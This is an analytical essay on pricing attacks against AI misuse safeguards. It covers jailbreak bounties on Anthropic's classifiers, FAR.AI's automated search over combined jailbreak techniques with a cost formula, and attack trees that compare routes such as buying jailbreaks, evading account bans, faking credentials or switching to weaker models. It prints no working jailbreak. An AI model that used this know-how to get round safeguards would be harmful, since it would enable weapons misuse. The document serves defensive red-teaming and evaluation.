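An unclaimed prize supports a narrower conclusion than Schechter's lower limit. It shows only that nobody who knew of the prize, was eligible for it and preferred this buyer found a break for less than the reward. A prize for breaking a weak system can go unclaimed because the people able to break it didn't know of the prize, weren't eligible or preferred another buyer.

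A prize that people know about is evidence of strength only if they are still paying attention to it. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, which runs them for other organisations. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many in its 52nd.

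Reports to a bounty programme decline partly because the easier flaws are gone, but also because hunters leave. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. A hunter also tends to find only a limited number of flaws in one product and then does better by moving to another. Few reports in a programme's second year may therefore reflect other companies' bounties more than the product's strength.

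Eligibility rules can exclude the people most likely to succeed, as happened with one of Anthropic's bounties described below.

A hunter may also prefer another buyer. Financial Cryptography reported that Russian hackers had sold an attack on a flaw in Microsoft Windows for $4,000 to anyone who could pay. The sellers could spread the cost of finding the flaw across many buyers, so the price of one copy doesn't measure that cost. Ten sales would have brought in $40,000, so selling copies at $4,000 each could have been more attractive than a $20,000 bounty. RAND's estimate for a certain kind of browser flaw is $500,000, which is 125 times the price of the Windows attack, so no single "market price" covers both. Sellers also consider more than price. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne's summary of research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price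 alone does not control the market, although HackerOne makes its money from bounties and is not a neutral source.

Finally, a hunter who could break the system for less than the reward may still decide not to try. Suppose a jailbreak would take 100 hours of work worth $10,000, and the first person to report one wins $15,000. If a hunter thinks there is an even chance that somebody else will report first, the expected value of the prize is only $7,500, which is less than the work is worth. If every hunter reasons this way, the prize goes unclaimed even though the jailbreak costs less than $15,000.

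Bounties pay most people poorly. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of rewards for flaws in two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, or about $1,160 each, and Firefox paid about $570,000 for 190, or about $3,000 each. Most recipients received only one reward, and the work typically paid less than a full-time job. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Other people, such as the developers' own staff, found the rest.

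The clearest evidence that low rewards can hide weaknesses comes from Google, which raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that bounty hunters found six flaws in the most sensitive group of products in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Unless those products became much less secure that July, the earlier count made them look stronger than they were.

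The numbers are small, and Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October, which may have attracted some of the extra attention. The response across flaws of all kinds was much weaker. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment raises the number of flaws found by only about 20%. Experienced hunters turned to the more valuable targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined, but the total number of newcomers did not clearly rise. A higher reward seems to work mainly by attracting the attention of a small group of skilled people, which a test of strength needs.

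### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic has published the most detailed results of prizes for jailbreaks, from tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these classifiers on examples that an AI model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From 800 applications, Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgment, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

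An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew the general design of the system, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. They sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

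The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They counted the periods in which each person used the system and calibrated the count with a survey of 69 participants, who may have overstated their hours. If success came at a constant rate, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. But this calculation treats different people's hours as interchangeable, and the average participant spent only 26. A safer conclusion is that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with a similar amount of work.

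Even this holds only for one definition of success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain, but the test required answers to all ten questions. A developer that accepted seven of the ten at half the usual detail would have counted nine successes. Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. But most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers, so the looser count would exaggerate the danger.

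One report did seem to answer everything. The researchers did not count it because they traced it to a deployment error that let participants receive some text after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a claim about the effort needed to defeat the whole system would have to count it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. A developer can therefore learn little from its strength about the strength of a classifier that customers would accept.

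### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a critic complaining that the public was doing the company's work "with no reward". Two days later Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

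According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did on days six and seven. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another a borderline case. It paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

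Luck could explain why the classifiers appeared to do much worse in the public test than in the private one. If both systems took an average of 3,700 hours of work to break, the prototype would have had a 28% chance of surviving 4,720 hours. The average for the second system is also very uncertain because it is based on a single success. Under the constant-rate model, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 660 hours to almost 150,000. The two tests also involved different systems, questions and people.

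Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

By Schechter's rule, the claimed prize means that the system cost at most $20,000 to break. The rule assumes that the winners would have sold the jailbreak to a criminal for the same amount. That may be plausible for some software flaws, but people who enter a public contest for a safety project would probably refuse to help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic also paid little for the work, about $15 for each hour that participants spent, compared with about $20 in the private bounty. Many participants must have worked for interest or reputation,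 which a criminal can't easily offer. Hiring people for the same 3,700 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $370,000.

### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested four later systems with bounties whose top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Participants again had eight questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

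| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version, which also uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

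Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. That rate is low enough for a developer to use the system, which answers the main objection to the 2025 prototype.

The ranking of the four systems is less certain. If the first and last were equally strong per query, the last would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading guides, and shifted prize money from partial successes to universal ones. Cunningham and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells models with these safeguards, but their figures are detailed enough for others to check the arithmetic.

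The third system is the best example of why an unclaimed prize doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. No participant in its bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, although the top reward was $35,000. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Schechter's lower limit may still have been right, since the experts' work could easily have cost more than $35,000, but nobody published its cost.

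The bounty supports the claim that people like its participants will rarely find a universal jailbreak for the final version in a few dozen hours. If their success rate were constant, the mean time to find one would be above about 580 hours, at 95% confidence. This evidence does not extend to experts with automated tools, who had broken the system before the bounty.

### Designing a bounty

The reward has to compensate hunters for the risk of getting nothing. In the earlier example, a hunter with an even chance of being paid would spend $10,000 on an attack only if the prize were more than $20,000. A developer who wants to show that a break costs at least $10,000 must therefore offer at least twice that. Raising the reward in announced steps, as Schechter suggests, would show how much interest each amount attracts. It is best to do this before release, because a hunter who has found a jailbreak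 may hold it back for a few weeks in the hope of a higher reward, and other people could find and use it in the meantime.

Open entry brings in more kinds of skill. Maillart and colleagues found that doubling the number of participants was associated with slightly more than twice as many flaws, so they advise programmes to recruit new people instead of trying to keep successful ones. But an open contest on dangerous questions may also give would-be criminals practice and cover for their attempts. Choosing questions whose answers are not themselves hazardous, as Anthropic did for its private bounty, reduces the danger. A developer could hold an open contest with such questions and invite proven experts, including people who have beaten its earlier systems, to a second one with more realistic questions. But if it vets entrants, it can't accept the anonymous reports that Schechter relied on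 to bring secretly sold flaws back to the developer.

Partial rewards keep people working on a system that nobody can break completely, and they provide information about near misses. They also draw effort towards easy questions and weak grading. In the private bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest. An answer earned its reward once it had half the full detail, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later added 5% for each answer with at least three quarters of the detail. It seems sensible to pay something for partial success but keep most of the money for a jailbreak that meets the full definition in the effort claim.

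How much outsiders can learn from the result depends on what the developer discloses. The developer should publish the definition of success before the attempts begin, and afterwards the number of participants, their hours, the rewards and every break, including those caused by faulty deployment. It can keep the jailbreak secret until it has repaired the weakness. Schechter proposed that a trusted third party confirm that a flaw is real and that the buyer paid the stated price, without revealing the flaw. A similar referee for jailbreaks could also decide disputed claims. Hunters would then worry less about being denied a reward by a developer that grades their work itself and has an interest in reporting few breaks.

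## Estimating the cost in dollars with automated attacks

Bounty hunters rarely record what their work cost them. Automated attacks are easier to price, because a tester can run them thousands of times and AI developers charge a known amount for each request.

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as a success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes this measure for counting a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget, and proposes giving less credit to successes that took more steps. *Fair ASR* (2026) adds that many studies run each attack at its original settings, so one attack may look better only because it had a larger budget.

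*TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost per harmful answer by dividing the average spending per request by the success rate. In a made-up example, an attacker who spends $0.20 on each harmful request and gets 4% of them answered pays $5 per answer. But for an attacker who wants a universal jailbreak to reuse, the cost of finding one matters more than the cost per answer.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

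*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimates the dollar cost of bypassing the misuse safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mainly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, the software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer composed another 500.

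The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying all 1,500 combinations with every request on all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so it tested in three stages and dropped weak combinations early.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
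| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. An AI model graded an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details listed in a marking guide.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
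|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The two models that withstood the attacks ran at a medium reasoning setting in the first stage, while the other two ran at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference does not explain their better results.

The team also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Nearly all the successes in the main test therefore depended on the jailbreaks.

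### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who goes through the combinations, or candidates, in random order. He tries each one on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. He then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, including the first 8, and stops at the first one that succeeds on at least 75%. A candidate with a true success rate of exactly 75% passes this second test about half the time, and one at 85% almost always passes.

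His expected cost is

price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The price per request depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on the developer's prices. Suppose it averages $0.05 (all the inputs in this example are invented).

The number of requests per candidate depends on how many candidates survive the first 8 requests. If 5% do, the average is

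8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75.

The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests, the attacker tries 50 on average to find one. The formula adds up each candidate's estimated chance of passing both tests instead of counting the candidates that passed.

The last term raises the price when the successful candidates resemble each other. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, leaving out techniques that every candidate uses. For two equally strong candidates with an overlap of one half, the correction is 1.5. For ten equally strong candidates with identical techniques, it is 10. With a correction of 1.5, the expected cost is

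$0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5 = $47.81.

Timm and colleagues include this correction because they consider a cluster of similar jailbreaks harder to find than the same number scattered across the pool. This claim is doubtful for the attacker they describe. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, finding one that works takes about 48 tries on average, whether the 20 are near-copies or have nothing in common. Without the correction, the estimated cost in the example is $31.88. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how hard the weakness is to repair, since one fix may stop all the near-copies.

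### One test, several prices

The same tests give very different cost estimates depending on the attacker's goal and search method. The table leaves out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per jailbreak found, all domains together | $58 | $278 |
| Attacker who screens candidates first, by domain | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
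| Attacker who tests every candidate in full, by domain | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

For the first row, FAR.AI simply divided its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other rows use the formula, which includes a longer reliability test and a correction for near-duplicates, and they estimate the cost of a jailbreak for one particular domain.

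All three methods rightly include the cost of failed attempts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) shows how much this matters in the search for software flaws. In a campaign with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the run that found one showcased flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. All thousand runs together cost under $20,000. If the campaign produced 24 to 48 findings, each cost at most $417 to $833 on average.

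FAR.AI's prices depend more on the choice of method than on chance. The $278 price for Gemini is based on only 18 finds, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about $180 to $440. Changing the method can raise the price to $6,200.

Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro by every method, and Timm and colleagues found the same order at every setting they tried. The order of the domains depends more on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* prices Grok 4.5 at $24 in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The formula puts cyber at $206, the most expensive of the four domains with a find. The two methods would therefore give a developer opposite answers about which domain to repair first.

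The method also affects how safeguards are rated. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate if it costs up to $5,000, and strong if it costs more. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who screens candidates ($581) and strong against one who doesn't ($6,200).

Sending a single trial request before the full test reduces the median price for Grok 4.5 across the domains from $925 to $129. The lower price is more realistic because this screening is easy. A rating should assume the cheapest search a sensible attacker would use, just as people who test physical safes must choose the attack most likely to give the lowest score.

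All of these prices are averages, so they don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed on a small budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a survival curve for this purpose, counting how many attack strategies it takes to break a model on each harmful task. Tasks that no strategy breaks within the limit are treated as censored. Suppose the first strategy breaks 20 of 100 tasks and the second breaks 10 of the remaining 80 (invented numbers). The share that survives two strategies is then

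(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/80) = 70%.

A curve like this for universal jailbreaks would show the chance of success at $20 or $50 as well as the average price.

### The effect of expertise

Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6.3%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker would therefore need 1.3 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 among the expert's combinations, and 16 among the random ones.

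The main difference was that the red teamer consistently used techniques with a good record and left out those that seemed unlikely to help. The red teamer didn't tailor the combinations to any model or domain, so the results probably understate what an expert could do by concentrating on one model.

Even so, random search seems to be a good guide to where these two models are weak. Across the ten pairs of model and domain, the order of success rates was nearly the same for random and expert combinations (a rank correlation of 0.93). This supports using random search to compare the models, even though it greatly overestimates what an expert would pay.

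The formula has no term for the expert's time. Suppose an attacker needs 1.3 expert candidates and tests each on all 103 requests at the invented price of $0.05 per request. The requests cost less than $7 in total, while one hour of the expert's work at a hypothetical $100 costs more than ten times as much. For a weak model, a price based only on requests may therefore leave out most of the effort.

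### Models for which the search found nothing

Timm and colleagues give the price for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "more than $14.2k" in every domain. They base this lower limit on the rule of three, a shortcut for tests in which nothing succeeded. If a share *p* of all possible combinations works, the chance that *n* random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

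If a tester tries 1,000 random combinations and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work. An attacker who draws at random would then need at least 333 tries on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one combination gives a lower limit on the attacker's average cost.

Because the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, a share of 3 in 1,000 would mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks in the pool. The result is compatible with that many, and also with none.

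The $14,200 figure appears in all ten entries for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which of the two models is stronger. It also appears in the biology entries for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure mainly reflects the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried 100 random combinations and none had worked, the same calculation would have given about $1,420, and the safeguards would have counted as moderate. If 10,000 had failed, the limit would have been about $142,000.

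The $14,200 limit is also nearly the same whether an attacker screens candidates or tests them all in full. By the formula, an attacker who drops every failure after 8 requests should pay about a thirteenth as much as one who always sends 103. This suggests that the $14,200 assumes full tests. If so, the limit for an attacker who screens would be only about $1,100.

Timm and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This claim is too strong even for random search, because the calculation puts a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will get lucky and spend less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked and the average cost were $14,200, one attacker in 20 would succeed for about $730 or less.

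The $14,000 figure is not a minimum for other kinds of search. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 before its launch, often within hours, though it had inside access. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Three 40-hour weeks at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $12,000, which is below the supposed minimum. FAR.AI words the claim more carefully in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where the $14,000 applies to an attacker who searches "in this way".

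A tester can rank strong models only with a measure on which those models sometimes fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* rates 54 models by the chance that a single attempt breaks their safeguards. For chemical misuse, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average to break the first and 18 to break the second. These figures can separate strong models, but a tester can learn little from them about how much work it takes to find a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse across a whole domain.

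### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also uses its tests to make a simpler judgment, without a dollar estimate, of whether a model meets its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. The standard requires that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets a model to give usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI based it on defences that several developers already use and describe publicly. It wants all leading models to meet the standard because an attacker who is refused by one model can switch to one with weaker safeguards.

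Evidence that a model fails the standard is much stronger than evidence that it passes. One reliable jailbreak is enough to show a failure, whatever the right price is, and FAR.AI found hundreds for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that passes has withstood only 1,500 of more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee security.

The standard can also show whether a new version has improved. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

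### Errors and omissions in the price

To check the automated grader, FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. With these error rates, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would score only about 58%. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The grader therefore probably rejected some universal jailbreaks, which would make the reported prices too high.

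Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models. The grader's miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But the samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so the check could not measure how often the grader misses successes on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The problem is greatest in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes. Even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67% on average, too low to count as universal. This may partly explain why random search found no biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is probably not the main reason, since the same grader accepted ten for Grok 4.3. Both models also have stronger protection in biology. Without a jailbreak, Gemini's safeguards blocked at least 97% of biology requests before the model could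 answer, but less than 3% in any other domain.

The grader didn't check whether the answers were correct, so an attacker who needs correct instructions may have to pay more than the published price.

The choice of attacks has the opposite effect. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. They left out dynamic attacks, which use each answer to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many combinations and requests would cost too much. But they note that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. An attacker with a large budget would therefore have good reason to use dynamic attacks, which the $14,200 limit doesn't cover.

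The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to collect the techniques, write a program to combine them and find a way to grade the answers. That work could easily cost more than the $58 spent on requests, but later attackers can skip it once somebody publishes a similar program.

Finally, the formula has no term for banned accounts. The worked example takes about 956 requests. Suppose the safeguards block 900 of them, the developer bans an account after every third block, and each new account requires a $20 deposit that is lost when the account is banned. The attacker would need 300 accounts and lose $6,000, more than 100 times the $47.81 spent on requests. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Gleave favours a minimum deposit because resellers currently make it cheap to get around a ban.

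## Finding the cheapest path through layered safeguards

The effort needed to jailbreak a model matters only if the attacker has no easier way to get the same help. He might instead buy a jailbreak, lie to get into a programme for trusted users, or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A developer has to compare all the routes, because a strong classifier doesn't protect against routes that avoid it.

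### Attack trees

Security analysts compare routes with an attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into alternative routes and required steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the term, and its first example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Schneier calls this an OR node because any one of these is enough. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must get the owner to say it and must also be listening, so that step is an AND node.

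The analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest alternative. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest option for a thief without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person more, so that a bribe cost $80,000, the thief would use threats instead, and the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000.

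Schneier's other example is PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users worried about whether to use a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit key, although recording what someone typed was much easier than breaking either. He compared choosing a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

### A tree for an AI model

The table shows an invented tree for an attacker who wants a model's help with a harmful project. Vetted access means an account with relaxed safeguards for approved professionals.

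| Route | Required steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Break the model's safeguards | Refusal training 10 hours, classifier 25, avoiding bans 15 | 50 hours |
| Use another person's jailbreak | Buying it 8 hours, getting and keeping an account 15 | 23 hours |
| Get vetted access | False credentials 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Use a weaker model | Jailbreaking it 3 hours | 3 hours |

The analyst finds the cheapest route by working from the bottom of the tree to the top:

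1. Write the effort next to each basic step.
2. Find a node whose branches all have values. Add the values if the attacker needs every branch, or take the smallest if he needs only one.
3. Repeat until the goal at the top has a value.

Here the result is min(50, 23, 60, 3) = 3 hours. If the weaker model can't do the task, the analyst removes that branch and the minimum is 23 hours.

If the developer makes the classifier ten times harder to defeat, that step rises from 25 hours to 250. Breaking the safeguards then takes 275 hours, but the minimum is still 3 hours, or 23 without the weaker model. If the developer instead raised the account step from 15 hours to 40, buying a jailbreak would take 48 hours and breaking the safeguards would take 75. Without the weaker model, the minimum would rise from 23 hours to 48, so adding 25 hours to the account step would achieve more than adding 225 to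 the classifier.

This comparison slightly understates the classifier's effect, because someone has to find the jailbreak before selling it. If a seller spreads the extra 225 hours over 100 customers, each customer's share is 2.25 hours and the route takes 25.25 hours. With only one customer, the route takes 248 hours, and false credentials become the option that takes the least effort. An analyst who changes one value in a tree should therefore check which others depend on it.

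The tree also has to match the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students studying a system's security are unlikely to use bribery or blackmail, so their tree can usually omit those branches. The analyst may also have overlooked a route, so Schneier recommends having other people add attacks, over several months if necessary. An overlooked route can only lower the minimum, so even if every estimate in the tree is correct, the result is an upper limit on the effort the attacker needs.

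### Why the calculation works

Mauw and Oostdijk formalized this method in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). They treat a tree as a compact way of writing a list of attacks, each a collection of steps that together reach the goal. The invented tree contains four attacks. Two trees that produce the same list are equivalent, even if their branches are arranged differently.

Working up the tree gives the same answer as costing every attack on the list, provided that

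*a* + min(*b*, *c*) = min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*).

If an attacker must do step *a* and either *b* or *c*, the minimum total effort is the same whether we pick the easier of *b* and *c* before adding *a* or compare the two totals afterward. Analysts can use the same procedure for other measures if the two operations obey this rule. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) lists several such measures.

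| Measure | For alternatives | For required steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, all steps at once | Minimum | Maximum |
| Lowest skill | Minimum | Maximum |
| Highest chance of success | Maximum | Product |

If the steps don't depend on each other, three people working on the three safeguards at the same time could break the model in 25 hours instead of 50.

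The rule fails for the cost of blocking every attack, one of Mauw and Oostdijk's examples. Suppose every attacker needs an account and either a bought or a homemade jailbreak. Blocking accounts costs the developer 5 units, blocking bought jailbreaks costs 3, and blocking homemade ones costs 4. Adding the lowest blocking cost for each attack on the list gives 3 + 4 = 7, while working up the tree gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. The lower figure is correct because blocking accounts stops both attacks. An analyst therefore has to check the rule before swapping in new operations.

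### Steps that serve two purposes

The method also goes wrong when one step serves two purposes. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a locked office door. He can get past the turnstile by distracting the guard ($30) and through the door by following an employee ($80). A forged badge ($100) works for either. The basic method gives

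min($30, $100) + min($100, $80) = $110.

But the $110 figure assumes he needs a new badge for each point. If the same badge works at both, he needs to spend only $100.

A universal jailbreak works in more than one domain, so an attacker has to find it only once. Suppose a project needs a model's help in two domains. Separate jailbreaks for them take 30 and 25 hours to find, while one that covers both takes 40. The basic method gives a total of 55 hours, although the attacker needs only 40. In estimates of attacker effort, this error always makes the safeguards look stronger, because counting a step twice can only increase the total.

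An exact calculation has to consider combinations of the attacker's steps. Ten possible steps give 1,024 combinations, and 40 give more than a trillion. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) showed that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every such tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the tree has no shared steps, the basic method visits each node once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

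In the later version of that work, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that branches on one step at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. They then find the cheapest attack by visiting each point in the chart once. The chart can become enormous but is often compact in practice. If part of the tree shares no steps with the rest, analysts can also solve it separately. Skill needs no special treatment, because someone with the skill for a step has it however often the step appears.

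Similar methods can help a developer choose defences. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) adds the defender's measures to the tree and finds the cheapest attack against each combination of them. The developer can then see how much each increase in its own spending raises the amount an attacker must spend.

An attack tree for AI safeguards would probably be small enough for a computer to solve exactly. Getting good values for the steps is much harder, since many would come from a few timed tests or from guesses. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) offers a fast way to combine rough step values into a value for the whole tree, but only if no branches share a step.

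### The cheapest, likeliest and most profitable routes

An attacker may not choose the route that takes the least effort per attempt. The next table gives hypothetical chances of success for three of the routes and assumes that success is worth 100 hours of work to the attacker.

| Route | Hours per attempt | Chance of success | Average hours per success | Average gain from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
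| Buy a jailbreak | 23 | 30% | 77 | 7 hours |
| Break the safeguards | 50 | 80% | 63 | 30 hours |
| Use false credentials | 60 | 85% | 71 | 25 hours |

Buying a jailbreak takes the least effort per attempt, using false credentials is the most likely to work, and breaking the safeguards brings the best return. Breaking the safeguards also takes the least effort per success if each further attempt takes the same effort and has the same chance of success. A developer who reports 23 hours as the effort needed should therefore say that this is the effort for a single attempt, and that such attempts usually fail.

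The risk of punishment can change the choice again. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, calculate an attacker's average profit as

−cost + *p* × (gain − penalty after success) − (1 − *p*) × penalty after failure,

where *p* is the chance of success and each penalty is an average that includes the chance of escaping it. They apply the formula to a competitor who wants to steal a software company's code for a gain of $6 million. The case comes from a real analysis with all the numbers changed.

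| Route | Cost | Chance of success | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |
| Attack the network | $11,000 | 0.27% | $4,289 |
| Burgle the office | $101,000 | 45% | $2,489,000 |

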